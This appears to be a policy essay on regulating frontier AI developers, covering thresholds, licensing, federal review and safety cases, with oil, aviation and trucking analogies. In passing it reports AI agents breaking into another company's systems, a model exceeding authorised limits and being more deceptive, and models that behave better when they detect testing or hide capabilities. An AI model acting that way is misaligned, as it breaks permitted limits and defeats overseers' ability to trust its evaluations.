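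The neolab would still fall outside the middle tier, because the bill requires a company to meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds. If either were enough, the neolab would need a framework and an audit as soon as it had spent $1bn. It would also owe none of the lowest tier's public reports, because these are due only when a company offers a model to others, and the neolab has released nothing. The government would know about the neolab's model mainly from incident reports, and would rely on the neolab to make them honestly.

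The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100m on computing to train frontier models. It had no revenue test, so it would have included the neolab. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, partly by adding the same $500m revenue threshold.

The AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran applies both kinds of test differently. Training the system must have cost more than $100m at American cloud prices, and the operator must have earned at least $500m from that system in the previous year. Using cloud prices stops a company from claiming a lower cost because it owns the chips. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill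 Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach involved an unreleased model and began inside a structured test, while the bill covers systems offered to others and incidents outside such tests. The bill might therefore not have covered the incident that prompted it.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for regulating companies instead of models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), for the Carnegie Endowment. They suggested a threshold such as annual spending on AI research and development. They argued that training compute has become a worse guide to a model's abilities, and that many dangers, such as poorly protected weights or unsupervised agents, aren't tied to a single model. To address these dangers, they argued, regulators need to examine a company's security and management as a whole, including systems it hasn't released.

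A developer that copied the leaders' methods for $50m would fall below any spending threshold high enough to exempt ordinary start-ups. A law could use both tests and cover any company that met either.

As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to train models above a fixed compute threshold, but better algorithms let companies train capable models below it. If better algorithms cut the operations needed to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the Act's thresholds but not lower them, so the department could exempt harmless companies, but Congress would have to act to cover dangerous ones below the thresholds.

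### Federal review before a release

The federal government already reviews some models before the public can use them. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Several agencies, including the National Security Agency, were to develop classified tests to decide which models the process covers. The review is formally voluntary, but in the same month the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to two models, and asked OpenAI to limit a new model family to vetted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider.

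In September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord under which internal and external auditors assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) stresses that the accord is voluntary. Missing the White House's 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors therefore carries no obvious legal penalty.

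A company that has seen the government pull a rival's model may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls this arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration hadn't published the framework behind it, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn this practice into law, with independent organisations doing the testing.

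An unpublished requirement is probably harder on entrants than on incumbents. OpenAI can call the officials who run the process, and its chief executive signed the accord, which no neolab founder did. A small laboratory preparing its first release can't plan for a review without knowing whether one applies or how long it takes. A written licensing law might be easier for such a company to deal with, even if it demanded more.

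Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, has argued that delay is a large cost because a frontier model has only a few months to earn back what it cost before a better one replaces it. Suppose a model costs $2bn to develop and earns $300m a month for eight months, for a profit of $400m. A review that took up one of those months would cut the profit to $100m, and a review that took up two would leave the company with a $200m loss.

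This arithmetic assumes that the model's replacement arrives on the original date. If every developer waits a month, the replacement comes a month later, and the model still gets its eight months. The delay also does little harm if the company would have spent that month on its own tests. It does the most damage when some competitors avoid it, for example because they are abroad, or when officials clear one company faster than another.

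A delay of the same length is a greater threat to an entrant than to an incumbent. The incumbent can keep selling its previous model while it waits, but a company waiting to release its first model has no income and still has to pay for staff and chips.

### The argument over licences

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave the main reasons for considering licences. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers have trouble preventing misuse of a model once people have access to it. Models also spread when thieves copy the weights or developers publish them. Fines and lawsuits would come too late, so the government would have to act before release, and perhaps before training. They acknowledged that licences could slow innovation and entrench incumbents.

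Schiff emphasises competition instead. In October he argued that companies that put safety first risk falling behind, which makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A licence requirement would remove that disadvantage, at least among the companies it covered. Because this argument is about incentives, it would hold even if every developer were equally careful by nature.

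Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that a licence couldn't keep dangerous models away from people who meant harm, because the knowledge needed to build these models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also thought licensing would concentrate the market, and that if most businesses relied on two or three licensed models, one flaw could affect them all at once. They preferred to protect the likely targets, for instance by making computer systems harder to attack, which would help regardless of who built the attacker's model.

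Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, answered Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, is safe in every possible use, so governments should regulate the uses. He also argued that if AI is as powerful as supporters of licensing believe, letting a few companies have full access while everyone else gets a restricted product gives those companies enormous power.

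Howard's comparison with a pen works better for today's ordinary uses than for a model that breaks into other companies' computers without being asked, because in that case there is no user to regulate. His point about power is harder to dismiss, and it applies to governments as well as companies, since whoever grants licences can favour friends.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings Institution, 2023) that licences would protect the dominant companies from competition. He thought the government could still impose the obligations that usually come with a licence, such as a duty of care, without making anyone apply for permission. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act are closer to this approach than to licensing.

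Critics also say that licences deter the law-abiding and reward those who ignore them. In the example of the 100 companies, how serious this problem is depends on who bears the cost of the licence. When entry costs $3bn, 23% of entrants are careful. A licence that costs every company $2bn lowers that share to 20%. If half of the careless companies ignore the licence and save the money, the share falls to 18%, so the critics are right in this case. But if careful companies already do the required work, the licence adds costs only for careless ones. If that cost is $4bn, the careful share rises to 30%, even when half of the careless companies ignore the licence.

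Evasion weakens a well-designed licence but doesn't necessarily make it useless. How much evasion to expect depends on what a company is trying to build. A developer that needs 50,000 chips for two months has to buy or rent them, and a government could require cloud companies to check for a licence. A developer that copies an old frontier model for $12m is much easier to miss, and one in another country may be beyond the government's reach. A licence is easiest to enforce at the frontier, where most companies already have lawyers and there are the fewest companies to monitor.

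### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Safety advocates thought it was weak. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluators to assess developers, but the evaluators could certify themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Such audits would let the 100 companies meet the requirement cheaply on paper, and a careless company could pass nearly as easily as a careful one.

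The draft would also make it hard to block a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to go to a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would override the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would not let the Commerce Department set safety standards later, so Congress would have to pass another act to tighten the rules.

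Hashim also found improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including rules on company security and on models that escape containment. The court procedure is easier to defend than its critics allowed. Four months earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, then reversed the decision within weeks. An official who can stop a dangerous model on his own authority can also punish a company that has annoyed the president. Small entrants, who have less influence in Washington, might value a court's protection even more than Anthropic does. Still, a court that must hear a detailed case from scratch may be too slow to stop a model that is already causing harm.

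David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, attacked the draft from the other side, saying its compute threshold would catch start-ups. A threshold of 10^26 operations, as in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, would catch few of them for now. An H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a training run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140m at $2 an hour. If chips keep improving at their historical rate, the same run will cost about $50m in four years. Neolabs, which some people would call start-ups, can pay that, but few other young companies could.

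A compute threshold is more likely to catch a small company through fine-tuning. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so a start-up that spent $100,000 adapting a very large open-weight model might reasonably be unsure whether it had become a frontier developer. Legislators could settle this by counting only the computing that the company did itself. Similarly, the European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

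Sacks's complaint is about which companies the bill covers, and the safety advocates' complaint is about what it requires of them. The two are compatible, because a bill can require too little of Anthropic and still cost a small developer more than it can easily afford.

In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to benefit themselves. In Leland's model, incumbents do this by pushing for excessively high standards that keep out competitors. Anthropic's draft doesn't fit that model well. Its self-certified auditors and the requirement that the government win in court would keep costs down for both incumbents and entrants. The draft looks more like an attempt to get predictable, undemanding rules and prevent states from passing stricter ones. This is also a form of capture, but it would do more to weaken safety requirements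 than to raise the cost of entry.

Other incumbents have asked for federal rules. In its proposal, OpenAI predicts that AI systems that speed up AI development will increase competitive pressure among developers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A company would want common rules whether it sincerely worried about a race or hoped to write the rules itself, so the request alone reveals little about its motive. The details of the rules it supports reveal more, especially whether they would have stopped one of its own releases.

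After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published legislative principles that included giving the government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

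## Safety cases as a condition of operating, in North Sea oil and in AI

A government can try to keep unsafe AI models off the market by requiring developers to submit safety cases. The regulator then assumes that a system is unsafe until its developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Britain has regulated offshore oil platforms this way since 1993. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, each proposed AI rules that partly follow this approach.

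### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts and sketches an example safety case for a hypothetical model trained with 10^26 operations, which anyone with a free account can use online.

| Part | What it does | In the sketch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | States what "safe enough" means | The yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million |
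| Argument | Explains why the claim is true | The model couldn't cause such harm even if it tried, because it stays below a set of capability limits |
| Evidence | Supports each step of the argument | Test results, a report by outside testers, a record of how experts chose the limits |
| Setting | Says where and for how long the argument holds | Online access with monitoring, plus a margin for better tools and further training; beyond that margin, the developer needs a new case |

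They offer this only as an illustration and don't claim such a case would be good enough. Its weakest step is getting from the evidence to the number. A test can show that a model fails to design a pathogen, but no practical amount of testing can show directly that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10 million, so somebody has to judge that the limits are in the right place. The number also applies to one system at a time. If 30 developers each released a model that only just met it, the combined chance could be 3 in a million.

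Many developers have published safety frameworks, which set out a company's policy for all its models. A safety case is about one system, and it has to justify the policy as well as show that the company followed it. A developer that kept every promise in its framework could still fail to make a safety case if the framework's danger thresholds were too high.

The regulator also doesn't have to prescribe the tests. This could help a neolab with an unusual model design, since rules written around the incumbents' models might not fit that design. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules are often cheaper to comply with and make a company more certain that it is complying.

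The sketch argues that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Once a model is capable enough, its developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold or that it won't misuse its abilities. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues thought nobody yet knew how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems. By August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level in hacking, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That evidence made it harder to argue that the model couldn't do serious harm by hacking. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that safety cases about AI alignment have neglected how people use a system over its whole life.

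### Piper Alpha and the North Sea

On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by the American company Occidental, and killed 167 people. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump that day. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump when another one failed, so gas escaped and ignited. Neighbouring platforms went on sending oil and gas towards Piper Alpha for some time, which fed the fire.

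Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. He criticised Occidental's managers for treating major hazards superficially, and he thought the government's inspections had been too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. The Department of Energy was then responsible both for encouraging oil production and for offshore safety, and many of its rules specified particular equipment. Cullen recommended that operators make the case for the safety of each installation, and that the Health and Safety Executive, which was not responsible for promoting oil, judge it.

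The new regulations came into force in 1993. Each platform or rig needed a safety case that identified the hazards that could cause a major accident, explained how the operator's management controlled them, and showed how workers could shelter and escape. The Executive's specialists reviewed each case, so an operator couldn't choose a lenient reviewer. Operators of existing installations had until November 1995 to get their cases accepted and could keep producing in the meantime.

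The industry's trade association later said that companies had spent about £1bn on safety measures, such as moving the emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, before Cullen reported. The association had an interest in giving a large figure. The spending also came before the safety-case law, so it isn't a cost of that law. It does suggest that the disaster had an incentive effect, changing how companies already in the North Sea behaved before any new entry requirement applied.

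No British platform has since had a disaster on that scale, and serious oil and gas leaks became much rarer between the 1990s and the 2010s. It's hard to say how much safety cases contributed, because the regulator, the equipment and managers' fear of another Piper Alpha all changed at about the same time. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work in any industry, although practitioners mostly think they do.

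An accepted safety case didn't guarantee good maintenance. In 2003 two workers died after a gas release on Shell's Brent Bravo platform, and a court fined Shell £900,000. Between 2004 and 2007 the Executive inspected nearly 100 installations and found large differences in their condition, sometimes between platforms belonging to the same company. A requirement that screens companies can do little about these internal differences.

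From the early 2000s, large companies sold many of their ageing fields to smaller ones. Apache, an American independent, bought the Forties field from BP in 2003 and invested heavily to keep it producing. EnQuest, founded in 2010 to run mature fields, took workers off its Thistle platform in 2019 as a precaution after an inspection raised concerns about old storage tanks under the sea. The evacuation could be a sign of neglect or of care, but it probably reflects the platform's age more than either. Finding out whether smaller owners were less careful would require comparing the same platforms before and after their sale with similar platforms that weren't sold.

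These sales also don't show how the safety case affected entry. It clearly didn't keep small companies out, but nobody can count the companies that never made an offer, and oil prices, taxes and the cost of dismantling old platforms also affected who wanted to buy. Buyers also had a big advantage over a company starting from nothing. They needed an accepted safety case, but they could build on the seller's engineering studies and often kept many of the people who knew the platform. The closest equivalent in AI is a company that takes over a finished model along with its test results and safety staff, which is very different from downloading the weights alone.

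Before a new oil company owns any part of a field in Norway, the authorities examine its technical expertise, finances and safety organisation under a prequalification scheme. They may approve it to operate fields or only to hold a share in fields that others operate. In 2005, Norway also made entry much cheaper by starting to refund 78% of exploration costs to companies that had no profits to deduct them from, and many new companies entered.

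Norway therefore lowered the capital requirement but kept a test of competence, which is roughly what someone who wanted more careful entrants would choose. But the increase in entry doesn't show that prequalification improved the mix of entrants, since the refund would have attracted companies with or without it. Norway also differs from Britain only in emphasis, because Britain checks the finances and competence of licence applicants too. In AI, a neolab could go through prequalification before it had a model, but it couldn't write a safety case until it had a particular system to describe.

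### The proposals from OpenAI and Amodei

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

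Under its guidelines, developers should clean their training data so that models aren't rewarded for cheating, keep records that nobody can alter, and have an alarm that can automatically stop a training run, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training. By 18 November, however, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that this slows releases. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so the reviewers described are OpenAI's own.

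In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls for a law and sets out five principles for it. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, developers would have to assess the risks every time they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee.

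A risk assessment alone isn't a safety case, since it could conclude that the risk is high and still leave the company free to carry on. Combined with compulsory tests and the power to block, it comes much closer to one, but the government would apparently still have to show that the danger was unacceptable.

The two remaining principles are about speed. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), one would make companies wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic itself plans to try 14 days. The other would let the government block training or use when a model's capabilities pass a threshold and its safeguards haven't kept up. Companies would stay liable for harm even if they had followed all the rules.

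A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, which would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to cross a capability threshold. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

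The bills the companies support may be more informative than their essays, as with their earlier requests for federal rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agreed with much of Amodei's essay, but wrote in a social media post reproduced by Common Dreams that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, which attempted none of what the essay recommends. He meant the company's October draft. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that the draft would have let the government block a release if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1bn in damage. A requirement to assess every training run would constrain Anthropic far more often.

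### What an entrant would have to supply

Suppose a neolab needed an accepted safety case before it could continue training a frontier model. Some of the cost would be much the same for any company at the frontier, and some would grow with the model's abilities or with how much the company used it:

| Requirement | Mostly fixed | Grows with capability or use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations | Building test suites, hiring experts in biology or hacking | More kinds of test, repeated more often during training |
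| Security | Isolated computers, access controls, records that nobody can alter | Containment for models that are better at breaking out, protection from better-funded thieves |
| Monitoring | An alarm system and people to answer it | Computing power to check what the model does |
| Specialist staff | A minimum team | More people to investigate incidents |
| Outside reviewers | Setting up access and answering questions | Longer reviews of more dangerous models |

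Monitoring is the only item with a published resource estimate. OpenAI estimates that its system adds 20% to the inference compute it monitors, meaning the computation used to run a model rather than train it. According to Help Net Security, the system checks the model's internal activity at every step of its output and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI also said that its tighter security standards had caused significant costs and delays, but it gave no total. These are OpenAI's own claims, and it had reason to emphasize its safety spending a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

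Keeping people on call puts small companies at a disadvantage, though the 20% by itself does not, because it is proportional. OpenAI wants an alert within 30 minutes, and its staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 that the alert is a false alarm. A company that wanted one qualified person awake at all times would need at least five, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40. Five people are a quarter of the staff of a 20-person laboratory but a negligible share of OpenAI's.

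As an invented example, suppose the fixed costs of a safety case are $20m a year and monitoring costs grow in proportion to the developer's size. A small developer spends $200m a year on compute, including $50m on inference that it must monitor. Monitoring costs it $10m, so its safety case costs $30m, or 15% of its compute budget. A developer a hundred times as large pays the same $20m plus $1bn for monitoring, which together come to 5.1% of its compute budget. Fixed costs make up two-thirds of the small developer's bill but only about 2% of the large developer's.

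Incumbents can also reuse the same paperwork to comply with several laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under both California's law and the EU's AI Act, so the company would already have documented much of what a new safety-case law required.

An assessment before training puts newcomers at another disadvantage. A developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it has to predict what the model will be able to do. An incumbent can extrapolate from its own earlier models, but a company planning its first large run has none. It could train several smaller models to establish a trend, as a careful developer might do anyway, but this takes time and chips. A regulator that was strict about predictions could turn away careful entrants because they were new.

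The cost is much lower for a company well behind the frontier, which may only need a short argument that its model is too weak to do much harm. METR has published a template policy for such developers that requires more intensive tests and stronger safeguards only once certain conditions no longer hold. This seems a better way to spare small companies than a revenue threshold, because the exemption ends when the model becomes dangerous, even if it earns no revenue.

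### Passing on paper

According to Buhl and colleagues, every developer that has to make a safety case pays for documentation, but only those that don't already manage risk to a high standard also pay for better risk management. If they're right, a safety case is close to the most useful kind of requirement in the example of the 100 companies, one that costs careless developers much more than careful ones.

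That depends on the reviewer noticing when the work hasn't been done. Buhl and colleagues concede that review is subjective and that inadequate cases may sometimes pass. The best-known example of such a failure is from the British air force, where a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the case was full of errors and should have identified the danger. He thought the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

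These were established companies. People who already believed the aircraft was safe wrote a document that agreed with them, and nobody had to intend to deceive anyone. An AI developer could do the same with a model that has passed all its tests, particularly if the model recognises when it's being tested and behaves better. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI asks developers in its guidelines to track this behaviour and to set levels at which it blocks further progress, but a developer that didn't look for it would have cleaner results to show.

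Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, think reviewing individual models can't work, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, they warned that under Amodei's plan companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Their argument seems too strong for dangers that testers can observe, such as breaking into computers. It's more persuasive for a model that hides what it can do. A bad safety case for such a model might be worse than none, because the people relying on it would relax.

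How much it costs to pass a review without doing the safety work depends a lot on what the reviewer sees. A consultant could write a plausible 100-page argument for much less than the work it describes would cost. It would be far harder to fake months of unalterable training records with an evaluator in the building who can talk to the engineers. Six METR researchers have had this sort of access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. A team of six can't check everything, but a careless developer wouldn't know in advance what they would check.

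A reviewer also has to be careful about counting reported problems against a company. Punto Informatico also reports that Anthropic has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. A rival that reported 50 might have better systems, or might have looked less thoroughly. If regulators treated a long list as a bad sign, developers would soon learn to look for fewer problems or report fewer of them.

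### Whether the incumbents could pass

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a staff trial of a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment hadn't caught, and the company withdrew it, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. An honest safety case based on the original tests would have been wrong. OpenAI concluded that limited use is a necessary source of evidence. A rule that required all the evidence before any use would prevent developers from gathering it.

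Internal review has stopped at least one release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September for exceeding its authorised limits, and Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor. But Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since users wouldn't have liked the model, so it wasn't a proper test of whether a safety case can stop a model that customers want.

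Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. InfoCom reports that dozens of the company's technical staff had already moved to safety work and that more than 100 others were to follow. If one of the best-staffed safety programmes in the industry needed that many extra people to satisfy its managers, most neolabs, including conscientious ones, could not meet a demanding standard.

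If a regulator set the standard as high as the danger seemed to require, it might find that no company could meet it. It would then have to stop frontier training altogether, as some of Amodei's critics want, or accept whatever the best companies could manage. Accepting that would make the incumbents' current practice the standard for everybody else. A transition period like the one for existing North Sea platforms would help the incumbents further if they could keep running their models for two years while newcomers had to wait for approval. Such a period was easier to justify offshore, where the alternative was to shut down much of Britain's oil production.

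### Sharing the cost

Careful entrants would spend less if they didn't each have to invent the same tests. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) suggests that developers could test one another's models, report near-misses to each other, agree on technical standards, or pool computing power for safety work, which he thinks would particularly help smaller laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025.

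American antitrust law makes companies nervous about cooperating on safety. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, fix prices or divide up a market, and competitors can also get into trouble for exchanging sensitive information. Developing a test for biological risks together shouldn't raise much concern. Agreeing that everyone will pause when a model fails the test raises more, because it is an agreement to hold back a product, however good the reason. In 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their joint guidelines on which collaborations were acceptable. Felstead argues that even the possibility of a lawsuit can deter companies, and proposes new guidance or a legal safe harbour modelled on existing laws for joint research.

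Antitrust law may also protect entrants here. The main forum for cooperation, the Frontier Model Forum, consisted of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI when Felstead wrote, and it had published few details of how its members exchange information. None of its members had been founded since 2023. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. If these three incumbents defined an acceptable safety case, they could easily write a definition that fitted their own tools without intending to exclude anyone.

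For example, OpenAI wants to base capability thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But its published figures come from internal code that outsiders can't check, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. An entrant might not be able to tell whether its own model was above or below the threshold.

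Public evaluators would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because each developer would deal with the government instead of with its competitors. If taxpayers paid for the tests, developers would also avoid one of their larger fixed costs. The evaluator could keep its questions secret, whereas companies could easily train for a test they all had copies of. But as with any shared test, developers that rely on it will all make the same mistake.

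Even with public testing, the small developer would still have to pay for its own security, monitoring and night shifts. It could rent some of these from a cloud company that already runs secure data centres, much as it rents chips. In the invented example, cutting the fixed cost from $20m to $8m would reduce the small developer's total from 15% of its compute budget to 9%, which is still nearly twice the large developer's share.

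## Airlines and trucking after deregulation in the United States

Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which companies could fly scheduled routes between American states and what fares they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act of that year phased out these controls, and the government abolished the board in 1984. The Heritage Foundation's *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety* notes that the Act left safety regulation unchanged. A new airline still needed two approvals before its first flight. The Department of Transportation checked that the airline had competent managers and enough money, and that it seemed likely to obey the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checked its manuals, aircraft, facilities and staff.

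The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 removed nearly all of the Interstate Commerce Commission's restrictions on entry into trucking. Federal safety rules for drivers and trucks still applied, but new trucking companies faced far lighter checks than new airlines. In the late 1990s, a company could start carrying freight between states as soon as it had registered and bought the required insurance.

Both laws brought in new companies and lower prices. Moses and Savage (1988), in *Transportation Deregulation and Safety*, report that air travel became 23% cheaper in real terms between 1977 and 1986, partly because fuel prices fell. They also report that the number of trucking companies rose by about 19,000 after the 1980 Act. Airlines had to pass a safety examination and truckers didn't, so comparing the two might show whether the examination keeps careless companies out, but the comparison is rough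 because starting an airline takes far more money and expertise than buying a truck.

### Careless newcomers and inexperienced ones

As in the coach example, newcomers with more accidents than old companies may be careless or just inexperienced. These explanations predict different patterns over time, as does an incentive effect:

| Explanation | Newcomers' accident rate | Incumbents' accident rate |
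| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Stays higher even as each company gains experience | Doesn't change |
| Inexperience | Starts higher, then falls as each company gains experience | Doesn't change |
| Incentive effect | May be no higher than the incumbents' | Rises after the newcomers arrive |

More than one of these can be true at once, and an average can mislead. In a hypothetical group of 100 new trucking companies, all drive the same distance and none ever improves. Eighty have 1 accident per million miles and the other 20 have 6, so the average is 2. If half of the remaining high-accident companies close each year, the average falls to about 1.6 after one year and 1.3 after two. Anyone who saw only the averages would think the companies were improving. To find out whether companies improve, a researcher has to follow the same ones from year to year.

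### Airline accidents after 1978

Flying kept getting safer after deregulation. Accidents per flight were 54% lower in the ten years after the 1978 Act than in the ten years before it (Rose 1991, *Fear of Flying*). The rate had been falling since the 1950s, and it stayed close to that trend after the Act. It was slightly above the trend from 1987 to 1990, but four years are too few to establish a change in the trend. Deregulation therefore doesn't seem to have caused the improvement or noticeably slowed it.

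A good overall record could still hide bad newcomers. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, calculated passengers' risk of dying on a domestic jet flight. Rose gives their figures:

| Airlines | Period | Risk of death per flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1971–78 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| All | 1979–86 | 1 in 7.4 million |
| Those that existed in 1978 | 1979–86 | 1 in 11.8 million |
| 19 newcomers | 1979–86 | 1 in 870,000 |

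These figures imply that the newcomers operated about 5% of the flights but accounted for about 40% of the risk. The older airlines' risk fell by 79%, but the improvement is 66% when the newcomers are included. The newcomers' higher risk looks like a result of selection or inexperience, since the older airlines became much safer.

McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, objects that Barnett and Higgins assumed deregulation couldn't have made the older airlines safer. It might at least have made them look safer, because after 1978 large airlines left many small towns to commuter airlines, which fly smaller aircraft. Small airports often have poorer navigation equipment, so an airline that stopped serving them could improve its safety record without taking any more care.

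The newcomers' figure also depends on very few events, because only 3 of the 19 had any passenger deaths, in one crash each. The definition of a newcomer is debatable too. Studies of fatal accidents counted both People Express, which was new, and World, which had flown charters before 1978, as newcomers. Some studies also included Pacific Southwest, which had flown within California since 1948.

The newcomers' safety record looks better when nonfatal accidents are counted as well as fatal ones. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler, professors at Berkeley, compared accident rates from 1982 to 1985 in a study published in 1989. Their 25 newcomers had a higher average rate than established airlines, but the newcomers' rates varied so widely that the difference wasn't statistically significant. Kanafani and Keeler also found no significant difference in FAA inspection ratings. If anything, the newcomers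 seemed to spend a larger share of their resources on maintenance, which is some evidence against the idea that easy entry attracted airlines that skimped on safety.

Evans studied 105 airlines and found that new ones had less than half the accident rate of established ones, after adjusting for other differences. Evans thought regulators might have been watching the new airlines more closely. Clinton Oster, who had studied the question since the 1980s, concluded in a 2012 review that newcomers were too few to measure their effect on safety precisely, but that the effect wasn't large.

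Fatal accidents are the exception. Oster and Kurt Zorn found that newer jet airlines had 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures from 1979 to 1985, compared with 0.22 for established ones. The newer airlines also had almost four times as many accidents due to pilot error as the largest established airlines, which could mean that their pilots had less experience or training. But an airline can choose to pay for experienced pilots, so a new airline with inexperienced crews may also be careless. Records of each pilot's flying hours and training would help to separate the effects of inexperience from those of carelessness.

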